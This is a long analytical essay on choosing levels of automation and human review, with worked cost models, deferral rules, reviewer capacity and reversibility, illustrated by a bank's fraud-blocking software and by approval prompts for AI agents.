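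People who rarely see errors have little reason to look for them, so high reliability can make people worse at catching the errors that remain. Suppose the bank's software wrongly proposes a block in 2% of cases and clerks catch 60% of those errors, so wrong blocks get through in 0.8% of cases. An update halves the error rate to 1%, but clerks relax and catch only 20% of the errors, so wrong blocks still get through in 0.8% of cases. Whether clerks would relax that much is an empirical question, but the bank can't assume that its old catch rate will hold after an update.

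### Doctors working with AI

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The AI's explanations did not reliably prevent this, and sometimes increased trust in wrong recommendations. People were also more likely to defer to the AI when an answer was hard to verify. Manzey and colleagues similarly found that students completed nearly all the checks for simple faults but fewer for complex ones.

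Doctors can also fail to use advice that would have helped. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a large language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

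So adding a person to an accurate system does not guarantee that the two together will do at least as well as the better one alone. But the trial tested only one way of working together, on written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial that found a modest improvement with GPT-4, and other work suggesting larger benefits when doctors are trained in AI or when the tool is part of a collaborative workflow. An organisation needs to measure both how often people stop wrong outputs and how often they overrule or ignore right ones.

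### Approving the actions of AI agents

AI agents that write code or manage files often ask permission before they act, and a user may face hundreds of requests in one session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31 (some reports involved both problems), the prompts contained too little information for the user to judge the action. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

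These figures are not catch rates, because people report trouble more readily than uneventful approvals and nobody knows how many harmful actions users stopped. But the figures do show one way a system can lose its human check that laboratory studies of attention can miss. Users who find the prompts too tiresome can turn them off, and the catch rate for those actions before they happen is then zero.

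A long record of approvals is therefore poor evidence that an agent should be given more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Some vendors have responded by showing fewer prompts. Anthropic introduced an automatic mode for its coding agent, Claude Code, partly for this reason. With fewer prompts, people can spend more time on each one, but this helps only if the software still requires approval for actions likely to do harm.

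### Ways to raise the catch rate

One remedy is to have people judge a case before they see the machine's answer. The Berlin experiment supports this only indirectly. In it, 93% of unaided students correctly diagnosed the fault that many aided students got wrong, but it did not test people who judged first and then saw a diagnosis. A clerk who has already written down "probably genuine" has some reason to stop when the software proposes a block, though she might still change her mind and accept it.

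Having people judge each case before they see the software's answer also uses up much of the time that automation was meant to save. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer help because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. A bank could limit the extra work by hiding the software's answer only for expensive decisions and for a random sample of the rest.

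Another option is to plant errors for people to find. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it. Her objection applies most strongly to planting many errors in live work, where clerks might begin to reject good proposals too. Frequent errors are safer in training, and the training studies suggest that people learn from them. In live work, a few planted errors can measure attention without making the software seem much less reliable than it is.

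Cutting the number of cases each person reviews should also help, although direct evidence is thinner. In a simulated air defence task, people identified approaching aircraft as friendly or hostile. Designs that included people outperformed the computer alone when the load was low and people had information the computer lacked. Time was only part of the advantage, so a bank that halves a clerk's caseload should also give her information the system lacks, such as recent travel bookings or the customer's answers over the phone.

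Better permission requests could make each review more useful. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that they show whether the user could recover from the action. For example, a request to delete files might list the files and show whether a backup exists, instead of showing only a command.

### Measuring an organisation's own catch rate

It is easy to count how often people overrule the machine, but that doesn't show what share of its errors they catch. If a bank's clerks reject 1% of the blocks its software proposes, the software may be very accurate, or the clerks may be missing most of its errors. To find out which, the bank has to check the approved proposals for errors.

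Suppose the software proposes 10,000 blocks in a month and clerks reject 120. A second team investigates and finds that 90 of the rejected blocks were wrong and 30 would have been correct. The team also investigates a random 500 of the 9,880 approved blocks and finds ten wrong ones. At that 2% rate, clerks missed about 198 errors among all the approved blocks. Their estimated catch rate is 90 / (90 + 198), or about 31%.

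That estimate is rough because the sample contains only ten errors. A 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 20% to nearly 50%, and a larger sample would narrow it. The second team should not see the software's score or the clerk's answer, since either could influence the team, as the score influenced the clerk. Where possible, the team should also use stronger evidence, such as the customer's confirmation. The bank also needs to sample payments that the software never flagged, to count the frauds the software missed.

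To avoid having to find unknown errors, the bank can mix the software's past mistakes into the clerks' queue and count how many the clerks stop, provided that the system discards these planted cases before they affect any real customer. Past mistakes are better than invented ones, which may be too easy to spot. Planted cases should also be rare, because a clerk who sees a wrong proposal in nearly every third case, as Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists did, may behave differently from one who sees one a week.

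Manzey and colleagues also included an unaided group, to measure how many of the same cases people could solve without the software, and logged what participants opened. The logs help to distinguish people who didn't check from those who checked and missed the problem. More time might help people who didn't check, while those who missed the problem might need a clearer display or to judge the case before seeing the software's answer.

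The bank can use the same cases to compare designs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) assigned 80 volunteers to four approval interfaces and had each person decide on 12 actions proposed by an AI agent. Two of the interfaces presented identical facts in different layouts, so comparing them isolates the effect of layout. The actions included both legitimate and unsafe requests, so a participant couldn't get a perfect score by denying everything.

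*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gave participants the same 18 actions by an AI assistant under three arrangements. The assistant asked for approval of every action, asked only when it was unsure, or followed rules the participants had set beforehand. A bank that ran such a test for approval, veto and review after the fact would have to count errors consistently. It should count an error as missed if a clerk lets the veto period run out without objecting, and as found too late if a reviewer discovers a wrong block after the customer has lost her hotel room.

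## When is human review worth its cost and delay?

A bank that has measured its clerks' catch rate can work out whether their approvals are worthwhile. Approval prevents some wrong blocks, but it also takes clerks' time, keeps customers waiting and sometimes reverses a correct block. The bank can compare these effects in one inequality, although it will have to estimate most of the numbers.

### The break-even condition

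Suppose the software proposes to block a payment, and p is the probability that the proposal is wrong. A wrong block costs C on average. If the software blocks the payment without human review, the expected loss from errors is p·C per proposal.

If a clerk has to approve first, each proposal costs r for her time and d for the delay. She catches a share q of the wrong proposals, so the ones she misses cost p·(1 − q)·C. She also overturns a share f of the correct proposals, and each time the bank loses F because a fraud goes through. Approval is cheaper than no check when

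p·q·C > r + d + (1 − p)·f·F

The left side is the loss the clerk prevents, and the right side is the total cost of her check. Suppose 2% of proposals are wrong, clerks catch 60% of those, and a wrong block costs €500. A review takes €4 of a clerk's time and causes €1 of delay. Clerks also overturn 1% of correct proposals, at a cost of €100 each. The clerk then prevents 0.02 × 0.60 × €500 = €6.00 of loss per proposal, and her check costs €4 + €1 + 0.98 × 0.01 × €100 = €5.98. Requiring her approval therefore gains the bank only €0.02 per proposal, or €200 on 10,000 proposals.

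The result changes a lot if clerks catch half as many errors or if each error costs ten times as much:

| Catch rate | Cost of a wrong block | Loss prevented | Cost of the check | Gain per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | €500 | €6.00 | €5.98 | €0.02 |
| 30% | €500 | €3.00 | €5.98 | −€2.98 |
| 60% | €5,000 | €60.00 | €5.98 | €54.02 |
| 30% | €5,000 | €30.00 | €5.98 | €24.02 |

For approval to break even, clerks have to catch about 60% of the errors if a wrong block costs €500, but only 6% if it costs €5,000. So a bank with very costly errors doesn't need to know its catch rate precisely to decide that some check is better than none.

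The inequality compares approval only with no check at all, so approval can satisfy it and still leave large losses. In the last row, the errors that clerks miss cost €70 per proposal, far more than the €24 the bank gains from their review. The bank should then consider a better check, or stop the software from proposing such blocks.

The same calculation applies to the other human roles, with different numbers. Review after the fact has no delay cost d, but it avoids only the part of C that customers have not yet suffered. C is smaller if the bank can easily undo a wrong block.

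### Comparing a person with a machine

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposed a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures alone. The criterion uses the probability that each will miss a failure or raise a false alarm, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the prior probability of a failure, meaning how common failures are before anyone looks.

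Suppose a bank is choosing between a clerk and a program to screen large business transfers. A missed fraud costs €10,000 and a false alarm costs €500. The program misses fewer frauds than the clerk but raises more false alarms.

| | Frauds missed | False alarms | Expected loss if 1 transfer in 1,000 is fraudulent | Expected loss if 1 in 200 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 10% | 1% | €6.00 | €9.98 |
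| Clerk | 40% | 0.2% | €5.00 | €21.00 |

At the same skill levels, the clerk is the better choice when fraud is rarer than about one in 750 transfers, and the program is better when it is more common. Including the clerk's pay would move this threshold further in the program's favour. A bank that copied another bank's choice without comparing fraud rates could easily choose the wrong one.

With approval, however, the person and the machine work together, and the pair can behave differently from either one alone. In *Systems with Human Monitors* (1985), Sorkin and Woods modelled an automatic monitor and a human monitor as two noisy detectors whose errors are partly correlated. Designers usually set the automatic monitor's alarm threshold to give the best detection and false alarm rates for the machine alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this setting does not give the best performance for the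 pair.

Rare events make the difference larger. If one transfer in 1,000 is fraudulent, the program in the table would flag 90 fraudulent transfers and 999 genuine ones in every 100,000, so 92% of its flags would be false. People who get many false alarms may start to ignore them. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a person with automation may do better than a person alone only when the false alarm rate is fairly low. A bank might catch more fraud by having the program flag fewer transfers, if clerks then took the flags seriously. The bank has to choose the program's threshold and the clerks' role together.

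### Which cases to pass to a person

A bank can choose to review only the proposals most likely to be wrong. The 2% error rate in the first example is an average, which can hide large differences between proposals. Suppose nine proposals in ten have a 0.5% chance of being wrong and the rest have a 15.5% chance. If clerks catch 60% of the errors in both groups, reviewing all 10,000 proposals still gains €200. Reviewing only the 1,000 doubtful ones gains about €40,700, because the bank no longer pays clerks to check the 9,000 that are rarely wrong.

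C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for deciding which cases to send for human review in papers of 1957 and 1970. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) covers pattern-classification systems that may "reject" a case instead of guessing. The system computes the probability of each possible answer and rejects the case if even the most likely answer falls below a threshold. The threshold depends on the cost of an error relative to the cost of a rejection. If an error costs €500 and handing the case to a clerk costs €5, the system should hand over any case where its answer is more than 1% likely to be wrong.

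*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out that this version of the rule assumes whoever receives the rejected case never makes mistakes. With the clerks in the first example, who catch 60% of errors and overturn 1% of correct proposals, the break-even point rises from 1% to about 2%. Fewer cases are worth sending to less reliable reviewers.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule gives the best trade-off only when the system's probability estimates are accurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each category the system assigns, which did better on satellite-style images from several sensors. The bank would have one threshold for "fraud" and another for "genuine", which also makes sense because the two mistakes cost different amounts.

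### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) treats asking the user as one of three options. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. LookOut could open her calendar with an appointment filled in, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing.

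Horvitz gave every outcome a utility, a number for how good it is. If g is the probability that the user wants the appointment, the expected utility of creating it is

g × (utility if she wants it) + (1 − g) × (utility if she doesn't)

The other two options have formulas of the same form. Each is a straight line when plotted against g, and the program should pick the option whose line is highest. Asking is less annoying than an unwanted appointment but more trouble than a wanted one, so its line is usually highest in the middle. Asking then becomes better than doing nothing at one threshold, and acting becomes better than asking at a second.

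The same method works for a suspicious payment, with g as the probability of fraud. Letting the payment through has an expected cost of g × €100, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − g) × €500. If a clerk could always tell whether a payment was fraudulent, at €5 per review, the bank should let the payment through when g is below 5%, send it to the clerk when g is between 5% and 99%, and block it automatically when g is above 99%.

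With the clerk from the first example, the range in which asking for approval is worthwhile shrinks to between 69% and 98%. Below 69%, she would approve so many wrong blocks that letting the payment through is cheaper. The upper limit is the same 2% chance of error at which approval was barely worth its cost. In practice, a clerk who saw more wrong proposals would probably catch a larger share of them, so the true range should be wider, but an unreliable check is clearly worthwhile in fewer cases than a perfect one.

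The thresholds also change with circumstances. An unwanted appointment is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting should be higher. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so the threshold falls. LookOut let users enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds themselves. Horvitz noted that anyone who sets a threshold directly has implicitly assumed some set of utilities.

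### Learning whom to ask

Chow's rule depends only on how uncertain the machine's prediction is, but a case that is hard for the machine may be easy for a person, or just as hard. Suppose two proposed blocks each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so Chow's rule treats them alike. One concerns a purchase abroad, which a clerk can usually settle by phoning the customer, and she catches 80% of such errors. The other concerns an online purchase about which she has no more information than the software, and she catches only 10%. Each review costs about €6, but the first prevents an average of €20 in losses and the second €2.50.

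Methods for "learning to defer" try to account for the human expert's abilities. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) traces the first such framework to 2018, when researchers added the expert's decisions to the loss that the system minimises. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) jointly train a classifier that predicts the answer and a "rejector" that decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. The classifier can then specialise in cases where the expert adds little.

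Directly minimising the number of errors such a pair makes is impractical, so engineers train it to minimise a smoother substitute. Mozannar and Sontag proposed a substitute that is "consistent", which roughly means that minimising it leads to the best rule for the original goal, given enough data and flexible enough functions. Later work, including *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), extends such guarantees to choosing among several experts.

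*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) notes that these methods need examples of what the expert decided. Even years of a bank's records may be unsuitable if the clerks saw the software's proposal first, because they may have decided quite differently without it. The bank also needs to know which decisions were right. A rejector trained on last year's clerks may send new staff the wrong cases.

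### When reviewers are scarce

So far each review has had a fixed price, which is reasonable if a bank can buy more reviews whenever it wants. But a fraud team has a fixed number of people on any given afternoon, so each case that joins the queue delays others. Suppose a review takes four minutes and holds up 15 customers, and each minute a customer waits costs €0.10. The delay then adds €6 to the cost of the review and raises the break-even error probability from 2% to 4%.

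Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, build a mathematical model around this cost. Cases arrive at random, each with a risk score, and the system either handles a case automatically or escalates it to a team of human experts. The system should escalate when

expected cost of automation ≥ review fee + shadow price of capacity

The shadow price is the increase in total future costs from adding one more case to the queue. It grows as the queue gets longer, so a case needs a higher risk score to be escalated. A case that would get a review on a quiet morning may not get one in the afternoon rush.

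Wang and Rachev combine this with "reliability drift", periods when the same risk score means a higher chance of error. Drift makes automatic decisions more dangerous, which is a reason to escalate more cases, but the team can also expect much more work, which is a reason to save its time for the worst ones. Wang and Rachev conclude that the system should escalate more during drift. Their conclusion assumes that the first effect is larger, which a manager can't easily check in advance because the size of the second effect depends on the model's solution.

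They also derive a limit on what routing can achieve. For each drift state, they take the rate of cases too risky to automate, and they average these rates over time. If the average exceeds the rate at which the team can handle cases, either the queue grows without end or the system automates cases it shouldn't. The organisation then has to hire people or take on fewer cases.

Urgent decisions can wait too long for review even when the average load is below the reviewers' capacity. For example, ten clerks who each review 15 cases an hour can handle 150 an hour together. Normally 120 cases an hour need review, but during drift, which occurs a tenth of the time, 360 do. The average is 144, so the queue is stable in Wang and Rachev's sense. But a five-hour spell of drift leaves 1,050 cases waiting, and with capacity for only 30 extra reviews an hour afterwards, the clerks need 35 hours to catch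 up, which is too long to hold a card payment.

Wang and Rachev tested the model only in a simulation of content moderation, with invented parameters, reviewers who never make mistakes, and a controller that always knows whether drift is happening. Their policy cost 55% less than a fixed threshold. Almost all of the saving came from responding to the queue, since a policy that did so but ignored drift cost only about 4% more than theirs. The fixed threshold also looks like a weak baseline, because its average queue of 0.22 tasks implies that it sent reviewers roughly 3% of cases when they had time for far more. The paper also gives the team's capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, but five reviewers each handling 1.2 tasks a minute can do only 6. The direction of the advice is sensible, but the 55% figure is not a reliable estimate of what a real team would save.

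*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), a simulation closer to a real payment system, also suggests that staffing matters a great deal. It models Pix, Brazil's instant payment network, using public data from the central bank. Banks may hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and in the simulation the payment goes through if no analyst has decided by then. Under one fixed rule, 52% of alerts expired this way. Scheduling the same number of analyst hours to match the daily pattern of payments cut this to 2%. If analysts catch 60% of the errors in the cases they review, this change would raise the overall catch rate from 29% to 59%.

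Staffing also affected which rule worked best. With the full team, a simple rule that used fixed thresholds and automatically blocked the riskiest payments beat a rule that took account of the queue. With half the team, the simple rule lost that advantage. The simulation reproduced the share of fraud losses that Brazilian banks recovered in 2025, but not the share in early 2026, and it assumes how much harm a wrong block causes. It is better grounded than Wang and Rachev's simulation, but it does not replace a trial with real analysts.

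Several other 2026 papers address parts of the problem that Wang and Rachev leave out. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), a person's accuracy can change with the work they have already done, and their workload has upper and lower limits. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the system is still learning which cases to pass on, and it receives the right answer only after an expert has worked through the queue to that case. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) gives each worker a separate long-run limit. With only a system-wide budget, a router could stay within it by sending every task to one cheap, capable worker.

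Measuring the software's errors also takes reviewers' time. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, counts random audits of automated decisions toward the same human workload as ordinary reviews. In simulated audits on three public datasets, software decided 84%, 67% and 81% of cases by itself, while the total human workload came to 24%, 46% and 43% of cases. On the last dataset, which covers blockchain transactions, these figures imply that people did more audits than reviews of live decisions. Auditing too little delays automation because evidence builds up slowly, while auditing too much uses up the time that automation was supposed to save.

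A team with a fixed number of hours can rank cases by the loss a review would prevent per minute, then work down the list. A four-minute review that prevents €12 of loss should come before a 20-minute one that prevents €40. *From Alarms to Probabilities* describes a version of this for vibration alarms on industrial machines. Its tiers of alarms match explicit review budgets. Each tier's fault probability is estimated from a human-reviewed sample and corrected for reviewers' errors. Such estimates are more useful for ranking than labels such as "high" and "medium", which engineers may interpret differently.

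### A formula for the cost-minimising level

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, try to derive the automation level itself. They split the expected loss per decision into three factors:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails, which is p in the break-even condition. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, where A runs from 0 to 1. It corresponds to 1 − q, the share of errors that the check misses. E[S | H] is the average size of the harm, which corresponds to C.

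One way to choose an automation level is to add up the expected harm, the direct cost of running the system and the cost of human oversight at each level, then pick the level with the lowest total. At that level, a small increase in automation saves as much in running and oversight costs as it adds in expected harm. More severe harm or more frequent failures therefore call for less automation. This is ordinary cost minimisation, useful mainly because it separates how often the software fails from how often failures get through.

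The result depends on the strong assumptions that the failure rate doesn't change with the automation level, that every failure the system carries out causes harm, and that correct outputs never do. The curves for costs and the probability of harm must also be smooth and have the right curvature. Moving from approval to a veto is a jump, because the action then goes ahead when nobody responds, instead of being blocked. An organisation choosing between the two therefore has to compare total costs rather than use the formula's slopes. The formula also has no explicit term for people who overturn correct outputs.

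Srivastava and Sah have not tested the model on data. Their main illustration is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software installation reactivated old code. They assume a maximum loss of $500 million and a 90% chance that a failure would cause harm, then work backwards from the actual loss to a 98% chance of failure. But one loss isn't enough to estimate that chance, because a firm with a 1% chance of such a failure could have lost the same amount.

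They conclude that Knight should have put much more of its effort into oversight. Their scenarios don't clearly support this, because better testing cuts the expected loss to $45 million, while better oversight cuts it only to about $74 million. Both figures come from assumed probabilities, so they don't settle whether oversight or testing deserved more effort.

A second example is less sensitive to changes in its numbers. A lender processes 1,000 credit applications a month, 3% of its decisions involve a failure, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With little oversight, 85% of failures cause harm, compared with 15% under human review. Review therefore saves $1.05 million a month for $100,000 of extra staff and delay. An 85% catch rate is optimistic, but review would still pay for itself if it caught about 22% of failures. The example leaves out the good decisions that reviewers would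 wrongly reverse.

### Prices that nobody knows

A bank can use such calculations even though nobody knows what it costs to leave a traveller stranded without a working card. If it requires approval for every block in the first example, it is acting as if a wrong block costs at least €498, and otherwise as if the cost is lower. Managers who could never agree on an exact cost may find it easy to agree on whether it is above or below €498.

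The bank should also vary each estimate over its plausible range to see whether the decision changes. In the earlier audit example, the estimated catch rate was 31%, with a confidence interval from 20% to nearly 50%. Across that whole interval, approval loses money if a wrong block costs €500 and saves money if it costs €5,000, so more auditing would improve the estimate without changing either decision. If a wrong block costs about €1,000, the decision depends on the catch rate, and a larger audit may be worth the money.

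### Who bears the cost

The break-even condition counts everyone's losses, but the organisation making the choice may bear only some of them. In the case where a wrong block costs €5,000 and clerks catch 30% of the errors, approval prevents €30 of loss per proposal and costs €5.98. If customers bear 95% of that loss, the bank saves only €1.50 per proposal and pays €4 in wages. If it counted only its own money, it would drop a check that prevents five times its cost in losses. Rules that make the bank compensate customers would change its calculation, as would a decision by the bank to count their losses as its own.

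Errors can also fall mostly on a few people. Suppose 12% of proposed blocks are wrong for customers who are abroad and 1.5% for everyone else. If only one proposal in 20 concerns a customer abroad, the overall error rate is still about 2%. The bank could set a limit for each group, say 3%, and require approval in any group that exceeds it. Deng uses separate limits for wrong approvals and wrong blocks, and also measures errors by value, because the 1% of approved payments that are fraudulent might account for 10% of the money. However, splitting customers into groups leaves fewer cases in each, so each group's error rate is less certain.

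### Rare disasters

An average can also leave out the worst outcomes because nobody has seen them yet. Suppose one wrong block in 1,000 costs a business a €1 million contract, and each of the others costs €500. The true average is about €1,500. A bank that has studied 200 wrong blocks has an 82% chance of having seen no such case, so it would probably put the average at €500 and conclude that approval is barely worth its cost.

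Software can also make many errors at once. A faulty update might block 50,000 customers in an hour, and the expected cost per payment would reflect little of that risk. A long-run average is irrelevant to a company that a single failure could ruin. Knight Capital had nearly used up its capital by the time its staff stopped the faulty software, and another firm later bought it.

Limiting the worst-case loss can help here because it doesn't require estimating a tiny probability. If the software can block at most 200 payments an hour before a person has to look, and each wrong block costs €500, wrong blocks can cost at most €100,000 in that hour, however badly the software fails. The bank can then use the break-even condition within the limit. To set the limit, the bank has to judge how much it and its customers can afford to lose, but too low a limit would let fraud through during a real attack.

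### Errors that people and machines share

A clerk who is right about 90% of genuine payments when she works alone won't necessarily catch 90% of the software's wrong blocks, because the payments it wrongly blocks may also look like fraud to people. If half of the wrong blocks are like this, and clerks catch 30% of them and 90% of the rest, they catch 60% overall.

Seeing the machine's answer can lead a reviewer to repeat its mistakes. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people searching medical images raised more false alarms when the computer marked the wrong place than when it marked nothing.

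Shared errors also reduce the value of a second reviewer. If her mistakes were independent of the first clerk's, she would catch 60% of the errors the first clerk missed, and together they would catch 84%. In the example, most of the missed errors are the hard kind, so together they catch only 75%, even if their mistakes are independent within each kind. At €500 per wrong block, the second check prevents €1.50 of loss per proposal but costs more than €5. The bank would do better to spend that money on evidence that neither the software nor the first clerk had.

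## How should reversibility change the level?

The break-even condition included a cost of €500 for every wrong block that took effect, even if someone later lifted it. But a customer who phones within a few minutes and gets a clerk to lift the block may lose little more than some time and patience. An organisation that can reliably undo an action has less reason to make a person approve it first, so reversibility is one of the best arguments for a higher automation level. However, reversibility is easy to overestimate because people use the word to mean several different things.

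### Four meanings of "reversible"

Someone who calls an action reversible may have any of these in mind:

- Technical undo: somebody can restore the earlier state of the system. The bank can lift a block, but it can't recall cash that a thief has withdrawn.
- Time to notice: somebody who is able to undo the error finds out about it soon enough.
- Cost of repair: putting things right takes an acceptable amount of staff time, lost work and compensation.
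- Making people whole: whoever suffered from the error ends up as well off as if it had never happened.

Engineers usually call an action reversible if the system can technically undo it, which may help little if the undo comes too late. A bank can reopen a wrongly closed account in a minute, but if it does so two months late, the customer may already have missed her rent and lost her flat.

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, suggests treating reversibility as a continuum and asking what it would cost to reverse an effect. Taken literally, every act is irreversible, because the time spent on it can't be recovered. He also notes that an irreversible loss can be trivial, like that of a wisdom tooth. An AI agent can't unsend a meeting reminder, but hardly anyone would want to approve each one. Irreversibility calls for human approval only when the possible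 loss is also serious.

### What an undo is worth

Let u be the probability that somebody finds an error and undoes it in time, and K the cost when that happens, including any harm the customer has already suffered. C is still the cost of an error that nobody undoes in time. The expected cost of an error then falls from C to

u·K + (1 − u)·C

Suppose the bank lifts 80% of wrong blocks in time, and each of these costs €50 instead of €500. The expected cost of a wrong block is then 0.80 × €50 + 0.20 × €500 = €140. With 2% of proposals wrong, blocking first costs 0.02 × €140 = €2.80 per proposal, plus the cost of the later check. Approval costs €9.98 per proposal (€5.98 for the check and €4.00 for the errors that clerks miss). Blocking first is therefore cheaper if the later check costs less than €7.18 per proposal. A text message asking the customer whether she made the payment costs far less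 than that.

This comparison assumes that nobody later undoes the errors clerks miss, which is a little unfair to approval. But if the bank can undo those errors too, approval is even harder to justify. Clerks who catch 60% of the errors then prevent only €1.68 of loss per proposal, at a cost of €5.98. Even a clerk who caught every error would prevent only €2.80.

The automation level itself affects u. If a bank moves from level 7, where the software reports every block, to level 9, where the software chooses which blocks to report, its clerks may have less to read but find fewer errors in time.

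An average u can also mislead if the worst errors are the hardest to undo. Suppose one wrong block in ten costs €4,100, because a business misses a contract deadline, and the others cost €100 each. The average is still €500. If the bank undoes 80% of wrong blocks in time, but none of the expensive ones, the expected cost of a wrong block is €460 instead of €140, and blocking first costs €9.20 per proposal, not counting any later check. The bank should estimate u separately for each kind of payment, and perhaps require approval only for large business transfers.

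### Option value

Keeping an action reversible is worth more when the decision maker expects to learn something later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to keep a redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, which would effectively destroy it permanently. If the authorities don't yet know how the benefits compare, logging now takes away their chance to use what they learn later. Arrow and Fisher argued that the authorities should count this lost chance as a cost of logging. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year, known as the irreversibility effect. Under this result, someone who expects more information before later choices should take a less irreversible position today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested this on people and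 reported strong support for it.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, set out the basic model with two periods. If P is the future benefit of preserving the land and D is the future benefit of developing it, the option value is

E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

where E stands for the average over everything the authorities might learn. The first term is what they can expect if they choose after learning, and the second is what they can expect if they choose now, using only averages. The difference is never negative, because people who learn something useless can still make the choice they would have made anyway. It doesn't depend on any dislike of risk either. Fisher noted that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had nevertheless worked with the averages.

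Suppose the bank's software proposes to close an account permanently. Closing a fraudster's account saves €1,000, while closing a genuine customer's account loses €2,000, since she won't come back. There is a 20% chance that this customer is genuine. Closing the account today has an expected gain of 0.80 × €1,000 − 0.20 × €2,000 = €400, so it is better than leaving the account open. But if documents that show whether the customer is genuine will arrive tomorrow, the bank can wait and close the account only if the customer is a fraudster, for an expected gain of 0.80 × €1,000 = €800. The option value is the difference, €400, and the bank should wait if a day's delay costs less than that.

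The option to freeze the account first greatly raises the evidence needed to close it at once. If no more information is coming, the bank should close the account if the chance that the customer is genuine is below one in three. If the documents arrive tomorrow and a one-day freeze costs €100, it should close the account today only if that chance is below one in 20. The bank could therefore let the software freeze accounts by itself but require a person's approval to close them.

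Delay doesn't help if nobody learns anything from it. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to gather new information as necessary conditions for delay to have value. If nobody will read the customer's documents, the freeze has only drawbacks. Sometimes people can learn only by acting. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that the irreversibility effect can then disappear, and illustrates this with the release of genetically modified organisms. A bank can't learn how customers react to automatic freezes by waiting, but it can test the freezes on a few hundred accounts.

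Waiting can also be the irreversible choice. Sunstein points out that climate policy involves irreversible losses on both sides, because money spent on cutting emissions is gone, and so is the chance to prevent the warming that builds up during a delay. Irreversibility alone doesn't favour either side, so he compares the losses and concludes that those from climate change justify much larger investment in cutting emissions. The bank has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it releases a suspicious payment while it thinks, the money may be gone by the time it decides. If it holds the payment, it can still choose either way, at least until the hotel turns the customer away. Doing nothing until a person has looked is therefore a safe default only if it leaves both options open.

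### Making actions reversible

Designers can often make an action easier to undo, and so justify a level of automation that would otherwise be too risky. Each technique below improves a different part of the undo process.

| Technique | Example | What it improves |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | A new fraud rule applies to 1% of payments on its first day | Fewer errors happen before anybody notices |
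| Expiry date | A block ends after 24 hours unless a clerk renews it | The error ends even if nobody notices |
| Quarantine | Software moves old records to a holding area for 30 days instead of deleting them | People have longer to notice |
| Tested rollback | Staff regularly restore the database from a backup, for practice | The undo is more likely to work |

If a faulty update would wrongly block 50,000 customers in an hour, releasing it to 1% of customers first cuts that to about 500. However, such a small group may not include anyone with the unusual kind of account that triggers the fault. Giving blocks an expiry date helps customers who were wrongly blocked, but it also lets a thief try a stolen card again the next day. Quarantining data instead of deleting it defeats the purpose when the bank has to destroy the data, for instance because a customer has asked for its erasure.

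In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a preprint on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) writes that "reversibility converts an error into a cost" and calls reversibility the most important of five criteria for how far to automate an action. Under his rule, software may disconnect a live machine from the network by itself, within limits people set in advance, if automatic restoration exists and somebody has tested it. Otherwise a person has to approve each disconnection. The demand for a test seems right, because a rollback procedure can itself fail, and a team that has never run it has no good estimate of u.

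Ghanem would also use reversibility to decide what software may do when there is no time to ask anyone. An accountable person approves a class of actions in advance, and the software may take them at full speed as long as the organisation can reverse them within a time it can tolerate. Irreversible actions must wait for approval, and the software may not take them if there is no time to wait. That last rule is too strict for the reactor shutdown in the 2000 paper, or for any emergency in which failing to act would do more irreversible harm than acting.

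### The Replit deletion

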